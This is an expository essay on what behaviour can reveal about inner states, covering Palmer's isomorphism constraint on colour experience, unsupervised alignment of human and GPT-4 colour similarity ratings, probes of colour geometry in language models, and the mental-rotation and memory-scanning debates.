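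A genetic test could in principle identify a man with exchanged pigments, but it would not show how tomatoes look to him. The case is useful mainly because it offers a biological mechanism for one of the swaps. If that mechanism is possible, an investigator with only behavioural evidence has no good reason to exclude red–green-reversed people from the candidate class.

### The constraint

So far, the two people have had the same set of colour experiences and differed only in which lights produce which experiences. Palmer then dropped this restriction and asked when behaviour could reveal any difference between two people's colour experiences.

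Let E be one person's set of colour experiences and F another's. Each set comes with relations, such as "a looks more like b than like c", "a is lighter than b" and "a is a blend of b and c". An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping f from all of E onto all of F that preserves every relation. For the similarity relation, this means that

a looks more like b than like c exactly when f(a) looks more like f(b) than like f(c).

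Now suppose that whenever a light gives the first person the experience a, it gives the second person f(a), where f is an isomorphism. Both people will answer every question about the relations between their experiences in the same way. If f isn't an isomorphism, they will give different answers about some set of lights. Palmer's isomorphism constraint is that behavioural methods can determine the nature of colour experience only up to isomorphism.

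Two people can give some of the same answers about how colours look without sharing any colour experiences. Suppose three lights look red, orange and yellow to Ann, and blue, blue-green and green to Ben. Both say that the middle light looks like a blend of the outer two, and that neither outer light looks like a blend. Carol has the same three experiences as Ann but in a different order, so the lights look yellow, red and orange to her. Unlike Ann, she says that the last light is a blend and the middle one isn't. Having the same experiences as Ann is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaving like her, which depends instead on how a person's experience of each light corresponds to hers.

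The constraint would therefore hold even if colour space had no symmetries. The irregularities of real colour space could rule out every swap of ordinary colour experiences, but not a person whose experiences are unlike anyone else's and still stand in the same irregular pattern of relations.

The constraint also doesn't rely on colour circles or any other spatial model. An isomorphism can preserve relations that aren't distances, such as orange containing some red. Suppose people judged pink to be more like red than red is like pink. Distances in ordinary space couldn't represent this, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. An isomorphism would still have to preserve it along with the other judgements.

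The result applies the criterion used for the adding networks. The candidates are people with different colour experiences, and the experiments are questions about how colours are related. Behaviour can determine whether one light looks lighter than another, because all equivalent candidates agree on this, but it cannot determine whether a light looks red to Ben in the sense of looking to him as red things look to Ann.

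### Changing one person's colour vision

Palmer thought biology might reveal more than behaviour, and that the most promising experiments would change one person's visual system and ask that person to compare their experiences before and after. If a procedure reversed the red–green signal in Ann's visual system overnight, she would still say in the morning that red and green look very different and that orange lies between red and yellow, as long as she used "red" for ripe tomatoes. But she might also say that grass now looks the way tomatoes used to.

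That last report is about how an experience today compares with one yesterday, a relation the earlier experiments left out. Two versions of Ann's visual system can lead her to give the same answers to every question about colours seen at the same time, but different answers about how today's colours compare with yesterday's. An experimenter could then look for the smallest biological change that alters how colours look to her, and so learn which features of the brain matter for colour experience below the level of isomorphism.

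The comparison relies on memory, and some commentators on Palmer's argument objected to the proposal for this reason. If the procedure also changed how Ann remembers yesterday's tomatoes, she might notice nothing even though her experiences had changed. If it damaged her memory but not her vision, she might report a change that never happened. Palmer argued against these objections in his reply, *On qualia, relations, and structure in color experience* (1999). An experimenter could reduce the difficulty by reversing the signals from only one eye. Ann could then look at the same tomato with each eye in turn, and would need to remember its colour only for a moment.

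Even a perfect experiment of this kind would only compare Ann's experiences with her own earlier ones. It could show that grass now looks to her the way tomatoes once did, but not whether grass or tomatoes look the same to her as they do to Ben. Palmer concluded that objective knowledge of another person's experience appears impossible.

### Objections and replies

In *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, the philosopher Bernard Harrison (1999) rejected the possibility that the constraint is supposed to leave open, that two sets of sensory experiences could differ in quality but have all the same relations. He argued that nobody can coherently specify two such sets, and that such a difference is therefore not logically possible. If he is right, Ann and Ben as described above can't both exist, at least once all the relations among colours are included. Behaviour could then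 determine everything about colour experience by determining its structure. Harrison thus thought that behavioural and biological science had better prospects than Palmer suggested.

Palmer defended the idea that experiences have intrinsic qualities, which they have apart from their relations to other experiences. He also distinguished relational experience from relational structure. Seeing that orange is closer to red than to green is itself an experience, while the structure is an abstract pattern that experiences of another kind could share. A description of the structure alone leaves out what the experiences are like, so it is hard to see how it could specify them completely.

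Ann's overnight reversal is also a difficulty for Harrison. We seem able to describe the difference in quality coherently by comparing her experience now with her own earlier experience. If "grass looks to Ann as tomatoes did yesterday" makes sense, then "grass looks to Ben as tomatoes do to Ann" seems to make sense too, even though nobody can check it. Harrison could answer that the first sentence gets its meaning from the comparison over time and that the second has no such comparison. But then what we can meaningfully say would depend on what we can find out, which many philosophers would not accept.

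Robert Van Gulick, also a philosopher, was less critical of the constraint. In *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), he accepted that it places plausible limits on what outside evidence can show about colour experience. But he denied that it was a problem for functionalists, who define each kind of mental state by what causes it and what it causes. According to Van Gulick, functionalists argue for such limits themselves.

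He also objected that colour experience depends on relations outside colour space as well as inside it. Red might be exciting, for example, or yellow might seem warm, and such relations could break the remaining symmetries. If red were exciting because of how it looks, a person with a red–green swap would be excited by grass and calmed by blood, and an experimenter could measure that. But if people find red exciting because they have learned to associate it with blood and fire, the swapped person would have learned the same association and would react normally. As with colour categories, an experiment would have to separate the effect of the experience from the effect of learning.

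Palmer replied to objections of this sort by distinguishing a broad sense of "colour experience", which can include the feelings and associations that come with a colour, from a narrow sense restricted to the colour itself. The distinction helps him, but he doesn't strictly need it to save the constraint. We can add warmth, excitement and anything else to the structure and still ask whether a second person could have different experiences that stand in all the same relations. Each addition reduces the number of ways people could differ undetectably, but that gives no reason to think the number ever reaches zero, unless one already accepts Harrison's claim that a complete set of relations leaves no room for a difference.

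Van Gulick and another philosopher, Christopher Viger, criticised Palmer's case for a more radical claim, that something could have the right structure and no experience at all, a possibility philosophers call absent qualia. Palmer supported it with two thought experiments. The Color Machine is a device that responds to coloured lights and answers questions about them as a person would, apparently without experiencing anything. The Color Room adapts John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Van Gulick argued that neither example supports the claim. In *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* (1999), Viger argued that a system would have to be far more complex than the Color Machine to match human colour experience, and that the brain actively produces experience through processes that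 science can investigate. In his view, there is therefore no passive observer inside the system to notice differences that the structure doesn't capture.

Viger's point about complexity weakens the thought experiment more than it weakens the constraint. It is easy to believe that a box with three light sensors and a table of colour names has no experiences, but much less obvious that a machine has none if it reproduces everything people can report about colour and the processes that produce those reports. A black-box test can't distinguish the two machines if the simpler one answers every question in the test correctly. A functionalist who thinks that the internal organisation matters, as well as the answers, needs white-box access to check it. Palmer examined the criticisms of both thought experiments in his reply.

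The commentary "Swift and enormous" argues that if only structure is detectable, there is no motive for including intrinsic qualities in a theory, since no behavioural experiment could show that they vary from one person to another. This is a weaker claim than Harrison's because it doesn't require the qualities to be impossible.

Palmer's defence of intrinsic qualities is the relevant answer here too. People who believe in these qualities usually do so because they think they are acquainted with the look of red in their own experience, not because of how other people behave. They see no reason why that look should consist entirely in its relations to other looks. Sceptics can reply that this conviction is one more piece of behaviour, and that someone for whom red looked different, or had no look at all, would share it.

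The isomorphism constraint can't decide between the two sides, because its result depends on which candidates we consider. Under Koopmans and Reiersol's standard for choosing the class of candidates, it would be wrong to exclude people with inverted colours just because no behavioural test could detect them. A better reason to exclude them would be that a theory without intrinsic qualities is simpler, but the strength of that reason depends on whether such a theory explains everything that needs explaining, which the two sides dispute.

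### From experiences to representations

Part of Palmer's argument applies to any system's internal states, whether or not the system is conscious. Like Ann and Ben, two of the adding networks have different states that correspond one to one, and their outputs don't reveal which states each network uses.

The claim that behaviour determines structure is harder to extend to other internal states. Palmer could assume that people's similarity judgements reflect how alike their experiences are, because that is what people normally mean when they say two colours look alike. For other internal states, a judgement of similarity need not match the distance between the states.

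The same two networks could give identical similarity ratings for every pair of inputs, even though the distances between their hidden states differ. For the inputs (3, 5) and (6, 2), the hidden states are √18, or about 4.2, apart in the network that stores both inputs, and 6 apart in the sum-and-difference network. Suppose we attach a new readout to each network to rate how alike two inputs are. Both networks retain the full inputs, so each readout can first recover the inputs and then calculate whatever rating we like. Ratings therefore reveal the geometry of a network's hidden states only if we know something about how the readout uses those states.

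Behaviour may therefore determine less about representations in general than the isomorphism constraint suggests, because the readout can hide differences in structure as well as differences between the states themselves.

With white-box access, a researcher can in principle measure everything about a network's hidden states. Similarly, a scientist who opened a brain could find out which cells respond to red light and how they are connected. If Palmer is right, the scientist could know all of this about Ann and Ben and still not know whether red looks the same to both of them. That uncertainty is about experience, and it gives no reason to doubt that direct measurement can reveal the representations in a brain or a network.

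## Comparing the colour judgements of people and language models without labels

Similarity ratings are the easiest data on colour relations to collect in bulk. An experimenter shows people many pairs of colours, asks how different they look, and puts the answers in a table D, where D_ij is the rated difference between colours i and j. A language model can fill in the same kind of table if the experimenter describes the colours in text.

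Researchers usually compare two such tables by correlating them, which neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis. They match each entry in one table, such as red–orange, with the entry for the same pair in the other, and calculate how closely the numbers rise and fall together. But this assumes that what I see when I look at a red chip corresponds to what you see, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

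Suppose Ann rates how different three coloured chips look from one another. Red and orange are 1 apart, orange and green are 3 apart, and red and green are 4 apart. Dan has the same three experiences, but the red chip looks to him as the green one looks to Ann, and the green chip looks to him as the red one looks to her. His ratings for the same pairs are 3, 1 and 4. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is only 0.14, even though Ann and Dan have the same experiences, related in the same way.

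### Searching for the correspondence

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, treat the correspondence as something to discover. They use Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which compares two tables without using the names of the colours. Let Γ_ik be the weight with which colour i in the first table is paired with colour k in the second. The method looks for the weights that minimise

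Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. With n colours, each row and each column of Γ must add up to 1/n. A term in the sum is large if Γ pairs i with k and j with l although i and j are much closer together, or further apart, than k and l. The best Γ is therefore the correspondence that best preserves distances.

Three colours can be matched one-to-one in six ways. Each matched pair has a weight of 1/3, and the cost of a matching is 2/9 of the sum of the squared differences between the three pairs of corresponding distances.

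| Dan's colours matched with Ann's red, orange and green | Dan's distances (Ann's are 1, 3, 4) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange, green | 3, 1, 4 | 1.78 |
| green, orange, red | 1, 3, 4 | 0 |
| orange, red, green | 3, 4, 1 | 3.11 |
| red, green, orange | 4, 1, 3 | 3.11 |
| orange, green, red | 1, 4, 3 | 0.44 |
| green, red, orange | 4, 3, 1 | 4.00 |

The cheapest matching pairs Ann's red with Dan's green, so the method finds the exchange that the correlation could not identify.

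It would not have done so if Ann had rated orange as 2 away from both red and green. Exchanging red and green would then be a symmetry of her ratings, so Dan's table would be the same as Ann's, and the exchanged matching and the ordinary one would both fit the ratings exactly. The isomorphism constraint applies to this method as to any other analysis of the ratings.

Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, which can be matched one-to-one in more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways, too many to try. Their algorithm starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, so it can get stuck on a poor solution that no small step improves. They therefore ran it 200 times for each comparison and kept the solution with the smallest mismatch between the two sets of colour judgements. They used the colour labels only afterwards, to count how many colours the algorithm had matched with themselves.

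### Typical and colour-blind observers

The ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had a red–green deficiency. Participants saw each pair of colours for a quarter of a second and rated the difference on an eight-step scale. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled people into groups of 128. Each person in a group contributed 75 ratings, giving the group about two ratings per pair. The researchers then positioned the 93 colours so that the distances between them fitted the ratings as closely as possible, and aligned those distances.

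They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups. In the results below, "top 3" means that the correct colour was among the three with the largest weights.

| Groups compared | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

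Two typical groups therefore share enough structure to identify most colours, at least approximately, from their relations to other colours alone. The same is true of two colour-blind groups, but a typical group and a colour-blind group barely align.

A correlation would have made the comparison between typical and colour-blind groups look much better. In one example, their tables correlated at 0.66, against 0.88 for two typical groups. The alignment probably failed because reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people, while most of the other relations are similar. Kawakita and colleagues also simulated pairs of tables that all correlated at about 0.7, and found that the alignments ranged from nearly perfect to chance. Differences among only some of the colours can be enough to make the whole alignment fail, so a matching rate near chance doesn't mean that two groups see colours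 in almost entirely different ways.

The two groups also used different scales, 0 to 7 for typical participants and −4 to 4 without a zero for colour-blind participants. Both scales have eight steps, so I expect this difference to matter much less than the closeness of reds and greens, but using the same scale would have made the comparison cleaner.

### GPT-4's ratings

The same group had already applied the method to two OpenAI language models. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of hex codes, the six-character codes that web designers use for colours, and asked them to rate each pair's dissimilarity from 0 to 7. They averaged five complete runs for each model. They also calculated distances between the colours in two standard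 colour spaces, RGB and LAB. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, while distances in LAB are meant to approximate how different colours look.

| Compared with typical people | Correlation | Top-1 matching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB correlated with the human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 did, but the algorithm matched only four of the 93 colours correctly for LAB, against 85 for GPT-4. This suggests that GPT-4 did not produce its ratings by converting the colour codes to LAB or RGB and reporting the distance. If it had, its ratings should have failed to align with people's, as those spaces did.

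GPT-4's 91.4% and the 51% for two typical groups do not show that GPT-4 is closer to people than people are to each other, because the two figures are based on different amounts of data. The 2024 study averaged the ratings of all 426 typical participants, which gives up to about 16 people per pair, and GPT-4 rated every pair five times. The human groups in the 2025 study had only about two ratings per pair. Random errors in the ratings shift colours relative to their neighbours and lower the matching rate, so the 51% is low partly because each group had so little data. A fair comparison would need two separate human tables, each about as complete as those in the 2024 study.

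GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old models by now, and their scores are a poor guide to what current ones would do.

The ratings don't show how GPT-4 arrived at them. It might have worked out a position for each colour in a space that matches human judgements better than LAB does. Or it might have turned each code into a name, such as "maroon", and drawn on what people have written about colours with those names. Either process could produce the same ratings. The prompt also began with a statement that people had described the colours, so it could be read as a request to predict human answers.

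Shared language may have helped too. The participants were native English speakers, and the models presumably learned mainly from English text, according to Kawakita and colleagues. The researchers also showed colour patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and the matching rate was only slightly lower. So the result doesn't depend on hex codes, but a model that is shown a patch can still name its colour before rating it.

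### What a good alignment rules out

Alignment does provide evidence about inverted colours. If exchanging red with green, one of the three swaps that survived Palmer's tests, preserved similarities almost perfectly, then a matching that exchanged them would fit the ratings nearly as well as the correct one. Errors in the ratings would often make it fit better, and the algorithm would match reds with greens. Instead, the matching rate was well above chance in all 20 comparisons of typical groups. At the resolution of these ratings, the structure seems to be asymmetric enough to identify one correspondence to within a few neighbouring colours. Alignment could probably have detected a group in which everyone had ordinary colour experiences but with red and green exchanged.

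However, some of the asymmetry could come from the choice of colours. The red–green swap needs a green counterpart for every red. If the 93 colours lack some of these counterparts, the swapped matching will fit worse even if colour experience is perfectly symmetrical. Choosing colours in mirror-image pairs would make the test stronger.

The result is also weak evidence about individuals. One person contributes less than 1% of a group's ratings, so an unusual person would have almost no effect on the table. People do differ in which stimulus looks pure red to them, which Simoncelli, Charkhtab Basim and colleagues (2025) describe as well established in *Individual differences in focal colors and color naming*. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each, and they plan to collect them.

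Even perfect alignment between two individuals would not remove Palmer's main difficulty, because Ben, whose experiences are unlike Ann's but stand in the same relations, would give the same ratings as Ann. The philosopher Keith Allen makes a similar objection in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. According to Allen, the hypothesis behind this research is that people whose experiences have the same overall structure have identical experiences. He argues that this doesn't follow. Colours are so closely related that if red looks different to you, every other colour must too. Orange, for instance, looks partly red, so it could hardly stay the same if red changed. But if all the colours differ together, the relations between them can stay the same.

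I think Allen is right about the inference, but it is stronger than the one the 2025 paper draws. Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary for having the same experiences and say that it is not sufficient. Their example is the language models, whose ratings align with people's without giving us reason to think that the models experience colour. Allen makes this point too. His criticism applies better to the news coverage he quotes, which called the research "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same colour experiences. The University of Tokyo (2025), where some of the researchers work, was more cautious, calling the question "impossible to answer at present".

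Harrison's view that experiences with all the same relations can't differ doesn't justify the stronger inference from aligned similarity ratings to identical experiences, because the ratings cover only one relation.

### Measuring the internal states

Kawakita and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internal vectors because OpenAI had not released them. Researchers have since looked for colour structure inside smaller models with public weights.

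In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave several such models hex codes and measured the distances between the resulting activations at every layer. A shape like the human colour wheel appeared in the intermediate layers and then weakened towards the output. They caution that this resemblance is not evidence of human-like perception.

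In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) compared LAB with models' activations on colour descriptions written by people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores of five text-only models peaked between 0.20 and 0.26 on samples of English descriptions, mostly in the first few layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 at the last layer. Peak scores were three to four times higher for descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", than for those that didn't, such as "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models' colour geometry mainly reflects how languages name colours.

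That conclusion fits the idea that a model can give human-like ratings by way of words. But LAB is a doubtful standard here. It didn't align with people's ratings either, so a model's activations could match LAB poorly and still match human judgements well.

Both studies found that the distances between colours inside a model change from layer to layer, so the model doesn't have a single internal colour space that its ratings could reveal. As with the adding networks, two models could give the same ratings even if the distances between their internal states were quite different.

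Work on image models shows that the choice of human data also affects which network has the most human-like colour representation. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, report that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human similarity judgements, using both correlation and unsupervised alignment, and that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, seemed to come closest. Igali and Shamoi instead compared networks with a model of overlapping colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. After they controlled for distance in LAB, networks trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images scored about 0.46, while the two CLIP models they tested scored only about 0.2.

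Averaged judgements also leave out how much people disagree. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compares the colours that people and 162 vision-language models associate with 100 words and reports that the models' uncertainty differs systematically from the pattern of human agreement.

Brain imaging can test whether the same colour produces the same physical pattern in different people's brains, which similarity ratings can't. The University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* describes how Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels trained classifiers on the brain responses of one group of people and used them to identify the colours other people were seeing. If two brains had the same relations between colours but used unrelated patterns of activity, a classifier trained on one would fail on the other. The classifiers' success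 suggests that people share some of the patterns themselves.

Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports that the study involved 15 people and shades of red, green and yellow. The classifier might have mistaken one person's reds for greens if that person's red–green signal had been reversed, but such people are presumably rare, if they exist. Bartels said the findings can't show how it feels to see red.

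## Reaction times, mental images and memory search

The time people take to answer is also an output, though similarity ratings don't record it. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists hoped these response times would show what happens between a question and its answer. If people take longer when one feature of a task changes, some step presumably depends on that feature. One famous result seemed to show that people rotate picture-like images in their heads, and another that they check remembered items one at a time. For each result, other psychologists then described a quite different mechanism that would produce the same response times.

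### Turning objects in the mind

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) gave eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs were two drawings of the same shape, and the rest showed a shape and its mirror image, so participants could not tell the shapes apart by finding a feature that only one of them had. They pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as fast as they could while keeping errors low.

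The two objects in a "same" pair differed in orientation by 0° to 180°, in steps of 20°. Some pairs differed by a rotation in the plane of the page, like a photograph turned on a table, and others by a rotation in depth, which changes the outline of the drawing.

The time for a correct "same" answer rose almost linearly with the angle, from about 1 second at 0° to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler put the average rate at roughly 60° per second. All participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

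Rotations in depth took people no longer than rotations in the plane of the page. This counts against the simplest picture theory, in which people mentally rotate a copy of the flat drawing, because rotating a flat drawing cannot undo a rotation in depth. People must have used information about the object's three-dimensional shape.

Participants may have spent some of the time deciding which way to turn the object, but their times fell by no more than 20% when they knew the axis and direction in advance. Shepard and Metzler tentatively concluded that rotation itself might take up about 80% of a typical response time.

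Many psychologists took the straight line as evidence for analogue representations, which vary continuously with what they represent, as the height of mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seemed to be a problem for the digital computer model of the mind. Stephen Kosslyn became the best-known defender of mental images. His main opponent, Zenon Pylyshyn, thought the mind stores abstract descriptions, called propositions. A proposition about the letter R might be that a straight line meets a curve at its top end.

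People take longer to mentally rotate a shape through a larger angle, and longest at 180°. If they represent the shape as a description, it is not obvious why. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz argued that a description should be especially easy to turn through 180°, because one need only reverse the relations, so that "right" becomes "left".

### Anderson's translation argument

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour could not settle the dispute over how mental images are represented. A theory of representation predicts almost nothing without an account of the processes that use the representation, and a change in those processes can offset a change in the representation, leaving the predicted behaviour the same.

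Suppose a theory has three processes. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal state, T transforms that state, and D turns the result into a response, so the response is D(T(E(S))). Now let f translate every state of this theory into a state of another kind, such as a picture into a description, and let f⁻¹ translate back. The second theory gets the processes

E\*(S) = f(E(S)),  T\*(s) = f(T(f⁻¹(s))),  D\*(s) = D(f⁻¹(s)).

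T\* translates the description into a picture, applies the old process to the picture, and translates the result back into a description. As with the adding networks, each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so both theories predict the same responses. The two processes also pass through corresponding states in the same order, so if each step takes equally long in both, the theories predict the same response times.

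The argument requires the translation to be one-to-one, so that the second theory keeps every distinction the first one makes. If a theory says that a person stores only "a capital R, tilted", it cannot match the predictions of a picture theory in which the person remembers whether the R was bold. Both f and its inverse must also be computable, which Anderson thought would hold for any process a brain is likely to carry out.

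The condition on timing is harder to meet. As written, T\* does everything T does plus two translations, so the second system would need faster machinery to finish in the same time as the first. Anderson was willing to assume such machinery because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule it out.

His main example shows that the translations may not be necessary. In a related experiment, people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In an image theory, the mind can represent the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares. It turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and then compares it with a stored grid. If each step is 10°, say, a letter tilted by 120° takes 12 steps.

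In the rival theory, the mind stores a list of the letter's lines and curves, their lengths, the angles at which they meet, and the tilt of the whole letter. Turning the letter changes only the tilt, so the mind can reduce the tilt from 120 degrees to 110, then to 100, and so on, which also takes 12 steps. It doesn't have to draw the grid, turn it and describe it again at every step, as it would under Anderson's recipe.

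Gradual turning is an extra assumption about the process in both theories, whether the tilt is stored as a number or the object as an image. A system that stores the tilt as a number could set it to zero at once, but Anderson argued that the image theory explains the gradual turning no better, because a computer can turn a grid through 180° as easily as through 10°. Gradual turning may seem more natural for images because a real object has to pass through all the angles in between.

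Kosslyn's other experiments led to the same impasse. People took longer to confirm that an object had a particular property when they had imagined it small. Kosslyn proposed that mental images have limited resolution, like a coarse photograph. Anderson replied that people might equally well call up fewer propositions about an object when they imagine it small. Neither theory would have predicted the result without its extra assumption.

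### The cost of translation, and simplicity

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that Anderson's theorem supported Anderson's conclusions. He alleged fallacies in the argument, including the assumption that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. He also argued that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively.

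The construction requires an invertible translation. The grid and a sufficiently detailed description of the letter have one, since each can be reconstructed from the other. If a proposed image and a proposed description retain different information, experiments may be able to distinguish them by finding out what information people retain. Those experiments would not show whether people retain it as a picture or as a description.

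Translation could also require too much computation. If even the simplest description theory involved redrawing and redescribing the letter at every step, it would need much more processing than the image theory to produce the same result. Anderson had accepted in his original paper that this would be a good reason to reject the description theory. But he said that a simpler process had always turned up in actual examples, as it did for the tilted letter. His theorem shows that at least one imitation exists, but not whether the best version of one theory is simpler than the best version of the other.

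Pylyshyn objected that psychologists treat response times as more than outputs to be reproduced. In a 1988 talk, *Rules and Representations*, he imagined two theories that predict the same times. The first calculates each time from an equation. In the second, the time corresponds to the number of operations performed. He thought any psychologist would prefer the second.

That seems right, but it does not help with the tilted letter, where both theories rely on counting steps. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller calls two procedures strongly equivalent if they give the same outputs and their intermediate states correspond one to one, in the same order. By this definition, Anderson's imitation is strongly equivalent to the original, because f supplies the correspondence. A preference for theories with realistic intermediate steps therefore gives no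 reason to choose one over the other, unless it also takes into account how the system carries out each step.

Pylyshyn also pointed out that a claim about mental representation can be true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it. Anderson could accept this, because his conclusion was about behaviour and he made an explicit exception for decisive physiological data.

Anderson thought that considerations of simplicity and efficiency might at least reveal how many kinds of representation people have. Simplicity favoured a single format for words and pictures, because a mind with one format needs only one set of laws. Efficiency seemed to favour several. Programmers had added arrays and strings to the language LISP because storing everything in lists was slow, and Anderson found it plausible that evolution had favoured specialised formats for similar reasons. If experiments showed that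 complexity slows people down when they compare words but not pictures, a single-format theory would have to assume that the mind has a faster method and doesn't use it on words. Even then, Anderson wrote, one might learn that there are two formats without learning what either is like.

The computer scientist Herbert Simon proposed a more direct connection between speed and format. According to Waszek's *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (2023), Simon in effect defines a representation by the operations it makes fast. Waszek illustrates the idea with a university that shelves its student files by number. Finding a file by number is quick, but finding one by name means going through them all. The archivists could make searching by name quick by reordering the files alphabetically, or by leaving them in place and making an alphabetical index. Staff who notice only how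 soon a file arrives couldn't tell which the archivists had done.

On Simon's definition, both archives have the same format because both give quick access by name, so there is nothing further to find out. Response times can then determine format, but only because "format" no longer refers to how the information is stored. Waszek writes that this approach is now widespread in experimental psychology. It is reasonable for predicting what people find easy, but it does not answer the question Kosslyn and Pylyshyn were arguing about.

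Brain imaging has helped, but it has not settled whether mental images have a picture-like format. When people imagine objects, scanners often detect activity in visual areas whose layout resembles a map of the visual field. Defenders of mental images take this as evidence of a picture-like format. Critics can reply that activity in a map-like area does not show that later processes use its spatial layout. Settling that would require disturbing the layout and testing whether this changes what people can do with their images.

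Anderson thought experiments were still worth doing despite his result. Most models of imagery are not equivalent to one another, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes every model equivalent to it. He thought that no model at the time accounted for all the existing findings, so researchers had plenty to do before choosing between equivalent models became urgent.

Buller is more sceptical about using simplicity to choose between models. Preferring the model with the most efficient procedure assumes that the brain uses efficient procedures, and he cites a memory experiment as evidence that it does not.

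### Searching a short list

In that experiment, reported in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966), eight students saw lists of one to six digits. Two seconds after each list, they saw a test digit and pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it had not. The students made errors on only 1.3% of trials, so their answers revealed almost nothing about how they searched their memory.

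The average response time rose by 37.9 milliseconds for each digit on the list, from a base of about 397 ms. A straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the average times. In a second experiment, six other students used the same set of digits for 180 trials in a row, and the slope was 38.3 ms per digit.

Sternberg inferred that people search serially, comparing the test digit with the remembered digits one after another at about 38 ms each. The base time covers everything that does not depend on the list's length, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever.

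Sternberg also inferred that the search is exhaustive, meaning that it goes through the whole list even after finding a match. If it stopped at a match, a "yes" answer would need (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average for a list of s digits, while a "no" answer would need all s, so the slope for "yes" would be half the slope for "no". The slopes were nearly equal. They differed by 3.1 ms per digit in the first experiment, leaving out one-digit lists, for which "yes" answers were 50 ms faster, and by 1.6 ms per digit in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant.

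Sternberg had already suggested how an exhaustive search could save time, although Buller cites it because it seems wasteful. Suppose each comparison takes 38 ms, and finding out whether it produced a match takes another 100 ms, during which the search has to pause. Checking once at the end of a six-digit list then takes 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 ms, whereas checking after every comparison and stopping at the match takes 3.5 × 138 = 483 ms on average.

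### A parallel search with the same times

Sternberg considered whether people compare all the digits at once, in a parallel search. If all the comparisons started and finished together, longer lists would take no more time, but they did take longer in his results. If the comparisons took varying amounts of time and the person waited for the slowest, longer lists would take more time because they would be more likely to include a slow comparison. But each extra digit would usually add less time than the one before. Sternberg calculated the largest increase such a search could produce, and the observed increase was larger.

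His calculation assumed that the comparison times are independent. In the early 1970s, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed what can happen without that assumption. Suppose memory has a fixed capacity for making comparisons, which all the unfinished comparisons share equally. Each time one finishes, the others divide up its share.

Let v be the rate at which a single comparison would finish if it had the whole capacity. Suppose also that comparison times are exponentially distributed, which means that an unfinished comparison is always equally likely to finish in the next millisecond, however long it has been running, as long as its share of the capacity stays the same. With k comparisons left, each finishes at the rate v/k, so the next finish comes at the rate

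k × v/k = v.

The wait for each successive finish averages 1/v and has the same distribution whether six comparisons remain or one, because the number remaining cancels out. The time for a whole list of s items is the sum of s such waits. A serial search whose comparison times are exponentially distributed with rate v has the same distribution of total times.

If 1/v is 38 ms, both searches predict Sternberg's straight line and the same spread of times around it, so more trials or a more accurate clock would not distinguish them. This match depends on reallocation. If each comparison kept its original share of the capacity, the average times for one, two and three digits would be 38, 114 and 209 ms, an increase far too steep to fit Sternberg's line.

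In the serial search, 38 ms is how long one comparison takes. In the parallel search, the six comparisons for a six-digit list finish after 38, 76, 114, 152, 190 and 228 ms on average, so the average comparison lasts 133 ms. Sternberg's slope measures how quickly people get through the list, but not how long a comparison lasts or how many are in progress at once. Anderson cites Townsend's work on serial and parallel processing as another example of a question that behaviour leaves open.

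People may also differ in how they search, and averages across people can hide this. *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009) reports that exhaustive search seemed to occur only when participants also had to recall the list, and only in some of them. Other participants' strategies fitted a search that stops at the match, or a parallel search with limited resources. Sternberg's first experiment did ask students to recall the list after each answer.

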